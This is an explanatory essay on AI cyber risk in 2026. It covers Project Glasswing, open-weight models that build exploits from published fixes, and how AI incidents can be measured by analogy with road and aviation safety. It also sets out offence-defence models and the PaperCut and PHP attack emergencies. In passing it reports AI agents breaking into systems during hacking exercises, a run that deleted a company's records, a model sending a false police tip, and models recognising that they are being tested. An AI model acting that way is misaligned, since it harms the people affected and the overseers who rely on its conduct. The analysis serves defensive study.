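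Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within two months, finding software flaws was no longer the slow part for the roughly 50 initial partners. People still had to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need similar tools. About 200 had been offered them, or 1 in 1,000 if 200,000 need them, though many of the partners maintain software that many others use.

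In the same June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, less than three months later. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Z.ai is only one company, but one open-weight release is enough to end the buffer, so for this ability it lasted less than five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

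Publishing a software fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost an ordinary criminal could afford. The safe period for a flaw can therefore end on the day a defender publishes the fix. Mozilla could avoid this delay by shipping fixes as soon as it publishes them, but it couldn't make everyone install them.

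Some commentators thought the time had run out before GLM-5.3 appeared. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had made it largely pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's model. That was somewhat early, since CAISI found GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, significantly less capable than the best closed American models. By 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

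October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees reports of exhausted response teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. He may be right, but until attacks came, a rush of disclosures would look much the same whether defenders were using the buffer successfully or not.

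### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more recent discovery differently. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they were always there to be found. The companies reported them to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

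Defenders don't need those details. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses, so people can replace the old methods without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. Glasswing's partners, by contrast, had to find each flaw before anyone could repair it. Secrecy therefore hinders defenders less with encryption, but outsiders have to trust the companies about how serious the problem is and can't tell how much of the buffer has passed.

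Replacing the old encryption is a very large job. In 2022 the American government set 2035 as the target for moving its own systems to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They support the government's call for everyone else to hurry, and they acknowledge that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research. Even a quick replacement can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, because those copies still use the old encryption.

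### Several warnings at once

Toner acknowledges that buffers may not be enough. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that societies face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI itself.

A hypothetical example shows why the pace of new dangerous abilities matters. Suppose that preparing for each one takes 24 months and that it becomes widely available after 6. Society is then exposed for 18 months. If a new ability appears every three years, each exposure ends well before the next begins. If one appears every three months, society is exposed to six at any time and has eight preparation programmes under way, many competing for the same engineers and officials.

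She also thinks a single threat could be too much to handle. Someone might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Large improvements don't always require a new model. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one that no model had finished before. Power companies and hospitals might also find it extremely hard to overhaul their security.

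She still prefers preparation to restricting access, and the example partly supports her. Doubling the buffer to 12 months would cut the exposure from 18 months to 12, while halving the preparation time would cut it to 6. This assumes preparation can be sped up, which may not be possible for a water company with thirty-year-old control equipment.

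## Learning from incidents while the technology keeps changing

A water company can prepare more cheaply if it knows which attacks are likely. With most dangerous technologies, people have learned which harms are likely by studying accidents. They counted the accidents, worked out the causes, changed something and counted again. Carmakers, airlines and regulators have done this for decades with great success, but the process takes time, and AI developers replace their models within months.

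### How road safety learned

In 1925, road crashes in the United States killed 18 people for every 100 million miles driven, according to the CDC's short history *Motor-Vehicle Safety*. By 1997 the rate was 1.7, although Americans were driving ten times as far. The rate had risen for a time in the 1960s, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.7 in 1965, and in April 1966 engineers, doctors and lawyers met in Washington to discuss the problem. The National Academy of Engineering's *Traffic Safety* (1967) contains their papers.

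B. J. Campbell, a crash researcher at Cornell, complained that the states collected millions of accident reports and learned almost nothing from them. Officials knew that many crashes happened at weekends, but not whether tyres failed more often than they used to. Police wrote the reports mainly to establish who was at fault, which discouraged drivers from being honest. A driver who falls asleep and kills someone won't tell a police officer, Campbell said, but might tell a researcher in confidence.

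William Haddon, a public health doctor who became the government's first head of road safety later that year, thought people paid too much attention to drivers' mistakes. He divided a crash into the periods before, during and after the impact, and argued that people could save lives in all three. Some crashes will always happen, so engineers should also protect the people inside the car, and ambulances should reach them quickly. He said Americans packed their teacups more carefully than their families. He later combined the three periods with three sources of danger in a grid now known as the Haddon matrix. Some of the examples below come from *A life course approach to injury prevention*.

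| | People | Vehicle | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driving skill, speeding, drinking | Good brakes, visibility | Speed limits, road markings |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Airbags, a steering column that collapses | Guardrails, signposts that break away |
| After the crash | The victims' age and health | A fuel tank that doesn't leak | Speed of ambulances, quality of hospitals |

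The grid is useful because changing the behaviour of the person who caused a crash isn't always the best way to prevent the next death. A collapsing steering column, for example, protects careless drivers as well as careful ones. The grid also suits AI incidents fairly well, since its three rows are close to the categories of avoidance, defence and remedy used by Bernardi and colleagues. For the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, the entries would include Anthropic's instruction to invent tasks, the police spam filter, and the 81 days before anyone told the police.

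Since 1975, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has kept a census of motor vehicle crashes on public roads that kill someone within 30 days. Another agency estimates how many miles Americans drive, and dividing deaths by miles gives a rate that people can compare from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The rate jumped from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and then fell again. Even a count of deaths depends on definitions. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a rate of 1.38 for 2023, when NHTSA's was 1.26, largely because the council also counts some later deaths and some off public roads.

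A falling rate doesn't show which measure worked, so NHTSA compares cars built just before a change with cars built just after it. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combines the results of 82 such evaluations. Kahane estimates that, of 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, collapsing steering columns would have saved 121, seat belts another 369 and airbags another 129, while 381 would still have died. He also estimates that safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

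Kahane finds that safer cars had reduced the risk of death by less than 10 per cent by 1975, because so many old cars were still on the road. The CDC describes the results of the 1966 road safety laws as rapid, since death rates were falling by 1970, but most of the early improvement came from other changes, such as new motorways and a large generation of young drivers growing up. Safer cars made a big difference only after 1984, when states began to require people to wear the belts that were already in their cars.

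### What the method needs

This way of learning depends on four conditions:

- Similar accidents happen often enough to count.
- Somebody measures exposure, meaning how much people use the technology, so that more accidents can be told apart from more use.
- Investigators can find the causes.
- The technology changes slowly compared with the time it takes to collect and analyse the data.

Aviation has far fewer crashes to learn from than roads do, but better evidence about their causes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The test revealed metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built pressurised cabins. Every Comet had the same weakness, so one investigation helped to protect passengers on all of them.

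A transcript records an AI agent's actions much as a flight recorder records a flight. Developers can also replay the incident, which crash investigators can't do. But the underlying cause may lie in the model's weights, where nobody can yet locate a fault the way an engineer can find a crack in a part.

AI developers have most trouble with the fourth condition. NHTSA expects to finish its count of 2024 traffic deaths in early 2027. That delay does little harm, because most of the cars on the road in 2024 will still be in use. Sometimes the agency has to wait longer. Carmakers were already fitting electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, by 2002. NHTSA still had to leave it out of its 2004 estimate, because cars that had it hadn't yet been driven far enough. An AI developer that waited two years for good data would be studying a model it had already replaced several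 times.

### What a clean record proves

Developers may hope to learn from the absence of accidents. Suppose people use a system n times and nothing serious goes wrong. If every use carries the same independent risk p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

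Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if doctors have given a drug to 3,000 people without a severe reaction, they can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. The true risk may be much lower.

The rule of three can also give false reassurance about AI. Copies of one model share their flaws, so a million uses that never trigger a particular flaw are not a million independent trials. The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose an agent does 3 million jobs without a serious incident, which puts the upper limit on the risk at 1 in a million per job. If the risk then doubled every 4.7 months, it would be about 5.9 times higher after a year (2^(12/4.7)), and the limit would have to rise by the same factor.

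Collecting older data hardly helps. If people used the agent equally often every month, and the risk had always doubled every 4.7 months, even an infinitely long record without incidents would provide only as much evidence as 6.8 months of incident-free use at today's risk (4.7 divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

The 4.7 months is AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete, so the calculation treats capability as if it were risk. That is probably too pessimistic for accidents. An agent that does jobs twice as long has twice as many chances to go wrong, but to finish them as reliably it has to make about half as many mistakes per hour, so the risk per job might stay roughly the same. Newer models can also behave better, as Anthropic found when it simulated the software-library incident.

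The assumption is more plausible for deliberate misuse, since a criminal with a more capable agent can attempt attacks that used to be out of reach. But most criminals may already be making as much money as they want from simpler methods, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defences. Risk could also grow faster than capability, for example if companies give agents passwords and payment cards as they improve. The sixfold error is best read as a warning about how quickly a safety record could go out of date. With a doubling time of two years, the error would be only about 40 per cent. Finding out which error is closer to the truth would require figures for harm per use over several generations of models, which nobody publishes.

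### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars show that people can count an AI's accidents well when its job is narrow. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo's published analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent less common.

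The data on both miles and collisions are unusually good. The cars record every mile, and a federal order requires the company to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41 per cent of the reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. For human drivers, the company used police records from the same areas, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusted for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report.

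Waymo assesses its own safety here, but it publishes the data so that others can check it. The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an independent study by an insurers' research group that covered about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers found 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars that would normally go in a police report, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Without the mileage, nobody could tell from the counts which company's cars were safest.

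Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three says a company would need about 273 million miles without a single death to be 95 per cent confident of beating the average. (The average is only a rough standard, since it includes motorways and many old cars.)

Waymo also combines crash data from all its software versions, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to study. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have about 13 of them in 10 million miles instead of 7, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The company therefore relies on testing each version before release.

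These results cover only ordinary streets, because Waymo had too little experience of freeways to include them. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction site near Burlingame the week before, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department had already imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction sites in May, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to fix the problem. After the ban, Waymo stopped using freeways in every state. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its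 self-driving cars*.

The regulator acted on a handful of incidents, without waiting for a death or for enough crashes to calculate a rate. It could do this because everyone knows what a car should do at a closed road. People could also see that the first repair had failed, because the same mistake happened again.

General AI systems have no standard unit of use comparable to the mile in transport. One use may be a question about a recipe and another a week of unsupervised programming. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, the rate depended heavily on which transcripts were counted. The first scan found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After Anthropic had found a fourth and searched about 481 million transcripts, the rate was about one in 120 million. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the risk to someone who asks Claude to tidy a spreadsheet, because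 all four break-ins happened during hacking exercises. For open-weight models, nobody knows the total number of uses.

### What incident databases and reporting laws collect

The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, now describes more than a thousand cases, including deaths involving self-driving cars, wrongful arrests and fraud with cloned voices. Volunteers submit cases, mostly from news reports, and editors check them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to gather similar reports from the news. These collections help identify the kinds of harm that occur, but they can't show whether AI is becoming safer. If incidents tripled while use quadrupled, the risk per use would have fallen by a quarter. Incident counts also rise when journalists become more interested in AI.

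Governments have begun to require reports from developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has done so since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act has required them from developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | AI Incident Database | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Volunteers, mostly using news stories | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; members of the public may also report | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
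| What they report | Harm, or near harm, linked to AI | Catastrophic harm; stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, that lead to death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this greatly raises catastrophic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
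| What it misses | Harm that no journalist or volunteer notices | Most near misses, and harm the developer doesn't discover | Most near misses, and harm the developer doesn't discover |

California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of the incidents described earlier. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins, and the models didn't try to deceive Anthropic. The European rules might have covered the run that deleted a real company's records, if that counts as serious harm to property. The Philadelphia tip did almost no damage, so it would fall outside both. Anthropic published these cases anyway, but regulators looking for patterns can't depend on every developer doing the same.

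Neither law makes developers report how much people use their models, so regulators can't calculate incident rates from the reports. California will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027, but they will probably contain very few cases, and those will often involve models that have since been replaced. The reports may still be useful, because one well-documented case of a model deceiving its developer would matter more than any rate.

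### Near misses, tests and forecasts

For harms that are rare, new or too large to learn from by trial and error, people need evidence before the first disaster. Aviation gets some of this evidence from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

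In 1976 the government set up a system to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The waiver is meant to encourage the honesty that Campbell wanted from drivers. AI companies could give their staff similar protection, and a neutral body could collect reports from competing companies. Such protection weakens punishment, so the aviation system excludes crimes and accidents.

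Near misses have limits as evidence. People choose whether to report them, so a rise in reports may only mean that people trust the reporting system more. Somebody also has to recognise the near miss, which is easy when a pilot sees a mountain and much harder when an agent's mistake is in one of millions of transcripts. Lessons from one kind of near miss may also not apply to other risks. A hundred reports of agents sending unwanted forms would reveal very little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

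Controlled tests can produce rare events on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to measure their rate of fatal crashes directly. However, the simulations cover only crashes that humans have had, so they can miss mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make, such as those Waymo's cars made at construction sites.

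Tests of general AI have the same gap, and models may recognise that they are being tested. The results also depend on how much work the testers let a model do. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens in its longer simulated attacks, 40 times the cap on its short tasks, and thought they would probably have done better still with more. A test with a small token budget may therefore miss what a well-funded attacker could do.

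Forecasters can estimate a danger before anyone can test for it, but their record on AI is mixed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend for hacking ability, while experts greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Forecasters can improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened, but that works best for questions that are resolved often. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent may wait a lifetime to learn whether the estimate was accurate.

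Campbell told the engineers in 1966 that they couldn't wait for all the research to be finished before making decisions, but should start measuring to improve later ones. AI developers could do this fairly easily by publishing, for each version of a model, roughly how many jobs of each kind it did and how many went seriously wrong. Each figure would describe a model already going out of date, but comparing successive versions would begin to show whether the risk per job rises with capability, as the sixfold calculation assumes.

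## Attack and defence costs when AI automates both

A model that gets better at breaking into computers usually also gets better at finding and repairing their weaknesses, so more capable AI doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a successful attack costs compared with preventing one.

Strategists developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to explain wars between states. If a country must spend $3 million to conquer a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this ratio may hold only at one level of spending. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered,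 partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

This matters for AI because automation works like a large increase in spending on both sides. Hacking, fraud and epidemics also each have their own balance between attack and defence. Most of the modelling and the best evidence concern hacking.

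### A limited number of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for flaws in a program that its makers don't yet know about. Suppose the program has N flaws, the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger. The defender has missed a share of them, (N − min(N, D)) / N, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Multiplying the two gives the number of flaws that the attacker can expect to know about and the defender doesn't:

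E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws, the results look like this.

| Defender's effort | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, further searching by both mainly removes flaws the attacker could have used. For example, if a system has 10 flaws and each side finds 2 at random, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each side finds 4, the attacker can expect 2.4. Doubling from 5 to 10 leaves the attacker with none, because the defender has found them all.

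Defence wins in the end under three conditions:

- A fully defended point is safe. An attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has also found.
- The defender can afford to cover every point.
- The attacker succeeds overall only by succeeding at one of those points.

Attackers gain first because they can exploit the gaps before the defender has covered everything.

Missile defence does not meet the second condition. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 per cent of the time, two of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to protect itself completely. Phishing, which they left for later work, looks more like missile defence than like a search for flaws, because a mail filter that stops 99 per cent of fraudulent emails lets through ten times as many when criminals send ten times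 as many.

Software may fail the second condition too, because programmers keep adding flaws. The model leaves out new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive win for defence only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones arrive. The example of the Firefox browser suggests that this may be far off. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs repaired for a single version. Yet when Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox in the autumn, its attacks on the most recent versions relied on a further flaw that nobody had published. Either the spring search missed this flaw or programmers added it later, so Firefox had not reached the last column of the table.

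### Attackers who attract more attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't include time, so it can't show what happens while a known flaw waits for a repair. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat flaws as a queue. New flaws keep arriving, and the defender has to discover them, then repair them in the order of discovery. Meanwhile, attackers gather at every unrepaired flaw. Each attacker draws in others, uses the flaw once and leaves.

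The figures compare a starting point with a case in which AI doubles the strength of both attack and defence. All are illustrative rates per unit of time, such as a week.

| | Starting point | AI doubles both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching (capacity minus new flaws) | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.20 |
| Attacker growth (recruitment minus departures) | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
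| Average number of exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

The average stays finite only if discovery and effective patching are both faster than attacker growth. Both are faster at the starting point, but after the doubling only patching is, by a comfortable margin, while discovery, at 0.50, is slower than attacker growth, at 0.55.

A few flaws then dominate the average. After 10 weeks, the defender has yet to discover about 1 flaw in 150, and each of those has about 350 attackers on average. After 20 weeks, only 1 in 22,000 is undiscovered, but each has about 87,000 attackers. The number of attackers per flaw grows faster than the number of undiscovered flaws shrinks, so each period adds more exploits to the average than the one before, and the average grows without limit. Most flaws would still get a patch after a handful of attacks. A real average can't be infinite, because the world has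 a limited number of attackers and computers, but the damage could come largely from a few flaws that the defender overlooked.

The result depends heavily on which rates AI changes. To isolate AI's effect on attack and defence, Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rates at which new flaws arrive and attackers finish with a flaw. Attacker growth therefore more than triples while discovery only doubles. If every rate doubled, the same events would happen in half the time and the average would stay at 34. If attackers also finished with each flaw twice as fast, while new flaws arrived at the old rate, the average would fall to about 7.

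Defenders could also avoid this outcome by moving effort from patching to discovery. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, when the combined rate of discovery and effective patching is fixed, defenders do best if the two are equally fast. After the doubling, this shift could bring both rates to 0.85 and the average to about 4 exploits per flaw. This assumes that a unit of patching costs the same as a unit of discovery, and that people can switch from one to the other.

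How attackers are recruited also matters. Cosandal and colleagues analyse a second version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and in that version the average never becomes infinite. It seems closer to what happens when criminals run out of vulnerable targets, while the first version is closer to a flaw in software that almost everyone uses and few people update.

In their example, discovery becomes the slow step. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, repairs couldn't keep up with discoveries, which Pesoli and colleagues expect to be the usual pattern. An invented example using their accounting shows why. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws at $10 each, an engineer needs an hour at $100 to check each one, and one in ten is real. The total is $110,000, or $1,100 per real flaw. Making the reports free would save only $100 per real flaw, while cutting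 each check to six minutes would lower the cost per real flaw to $200.

AI can also help check reported flaws, for instance by building a working attack that proves a flaw is serious. But someone still has to review and release the fix, and Pesoli and colleagues think this burden will fall hardest on open-source projects, where the number of people doing this work doesn't grow with the number of reports.

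### When attacking stops paying

Real attackers also respond to the defender's choices, and some give up. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study this with a type of game in which one side commits itself first and the other then decides what to do. Their defender protects an AI system, such as an assistant that might obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. It chooses how quickly to find weaknesses before anyone uses them and how quickly to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. It doesn't search at all if:

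discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c

Here v is the value of access to the attacker per unit of time, r is how fast a unit of effort finds a weakness, and c is the cost of that unit. Below the threshold, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − √(product of the two rates ÷ threshold).

In the main example, the defender's discovery and repair rates are both 1 and the threshold is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time. If AI halves the cost of attacking, the threshold rises to 8, and the attacker succeeds 65 per cent of the time against an unchanged defender. If AI also doubles the defender's discovery and repair rates, the attacker succeeds 29 per cent of the time, less often than before AI. If it speeds up discovery but not repair, the attacker succeeds 50 per cent of the time, as before AI.

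So equal improvement in attack and defence helps the defender in Majumdar and Chavan's model and can be disastrous in the queueing model. The models make different assumptions about what attackers want. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker wants profit, and finding weaknesses sooner and repairing them sooner each reduce that profit. Attackers in the queueing model keep arriving however little each gains. The profit model probably describes ransomware gangs better, but it is a poor guide to the few people who want to cause damage for its own sake.

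Majumdar and Chavan also show that a sensible defender may decide not to deter attacks. When discovery and repair are both fairly expensive, the defender's cheapest choice can let the attacker succeed a third of the time, because stopping the remaining attacks would cost more than the losses they cause. The calculation includes only the defender's own losses. A hospital that loses its patients' records doesn't bear most of the patients' costs, so the level of security that suits the hospital may be too low for everyone else.

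In the model, when attacks cost only an eighth as much as normal, a defender who can buy faster repair does best to spend all the extra money on it. Intruders then have access for an average of 0.30 units of time per opportunity, compared with 0.79 if the defender can buy only faster discovery. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to real attacks.

### What attacks cost in 2026

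Actual costs are easier to find for attack than for defence. The table gives figures from AISI, which used the developers' advertised prices, and from Ament and colleagues.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking task | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Short hacking task, other pair | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | About $85 (either Opus model) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
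| Working attack on one Firefox version | | About $1,000 (GLM-5.3) |

The open-weight models were cheaper to run, but all the figures make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's prices for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of the simulated attack, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

The $1,000 figure for Firefox excludes more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on preparation and testing. A criminal would also have to pay some of that, but only until somebody shared a working set-up. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without breaking into it. They warn that this is weak evidence of Chrome's safety, since a better model or better instructions might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

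For comparison, Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million in 2024 for a working attack on Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for one on an iPhone. Buyers at those prices want attacks that are secret, reliable and long-lasting. The Firefox attacks would have worked only until Mozilla's fixes reached users, so AI has made less durable attacks cheap but has not cut the price of the best ones from millions to thousands.

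### PaperCut and PHP

Two emergencies in the autumn of 2026 show how these costs lead to harm. The first involved PaperCut, which schools and offices use to manage printers. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the company issued emergency patches on 27 August. Four days later, an attacker began using hundreds of AI agents and a Chinese open-weight model, according to the security company GreyNoise, which had been watching one of the attacker's servers. The attacker compromised the first real victim in just under four hours. Once the full campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and they eventually compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

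The attack was less devastating than those numbers suggest. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped at least one attempt, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still work against AI-driven attacks. But 12 is a minimum, because the attacker didn't immediately pursue every victim. Where it did take full control, it needed between 5 and 144 minutes.

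Agents also make mistakes that can harm the attacker. This attacker had told its agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised installations were in countries on the list. A criminal who attacks a country he meant to avoid may attract police who would otherwise have left him alone.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* similarly found no new method of attack. AI had mainly reduced the human work of developing the attack, correcting its errors and repeating it across hundreds of systems. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, c had fallen, so organisations that had been too small to be worth a criminal's time became worth attacking.

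The second emergency threatened far more computers. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had told them about the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

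By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The rush to repair may have prevented it. Five days without such reports are only modestly reassuring, though, because the PaperCut attacker didn't start until four days after the patch, and some intruders hide for months before they steal anything.

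### The case that defenders will keep up

The most encouraging precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Good fuzzers have been free for more than a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite them among the tools that have mainly helped defenders. Google began running fuzzers continuously on open-source software in 2016, after a flaw called Heartbleed exposed private data on a large share of the world's secure websites. By 2023 the project had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

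Defenders could test software before releasing it, and one repair protected every user who installed it. AI may give them another advantage, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the two searches as independent, citing research suggesting that people rarely find the same flaws. In the example with ten flaws and five units of effort each, an attacker who found exactly the same flaws as the defender would have no usable flaws, instead of 2.5. Defenders who get a stronger model some months before criminals do might find nearly everything the criminals' model could.

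Pesoli and colleagues point out that fuzzers made flaws easier to find without removing the attacker's advantage, because a crash still has to be turned into a working attack. That step took rare skill, which probably made it safer for everyone to have fuzzers. AI now supplies much of that skill, which weakens the precedent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, without human help, could turn 18 recent Firefox fixes into 8 working attacks, and 21 fixes to the core of Windows into another 8. Anthropic's public models could also build some when it switched off their safeguards.

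Attackers have also never come close to using all the flaws available. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Google counted 90 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 across all the world's software. Mozilla fixed more than four times as many security bugs in one browser in one month. Most of those bugs would not have made a useful attack, but the gap suggests that skill and motive were scarcer than flaws. Criminals also have other ways in, so cheaper attacks on software make only some break-ins cheaper. In a 2025 survey of breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers got in through a software flaw 20 per cent of the time and with stolen passwords 22 per cent of the time.

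Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) argues more broadly that new technologies of any kind rarely shift the balance between attack and defence for long. He points out that the share of the world's population killed in wars has risen and fallen for about six centuries without a clear trend. New weapons usually reach both sides, and a state that invents one has a reason to develop a defence because it may soon face the same weapon.

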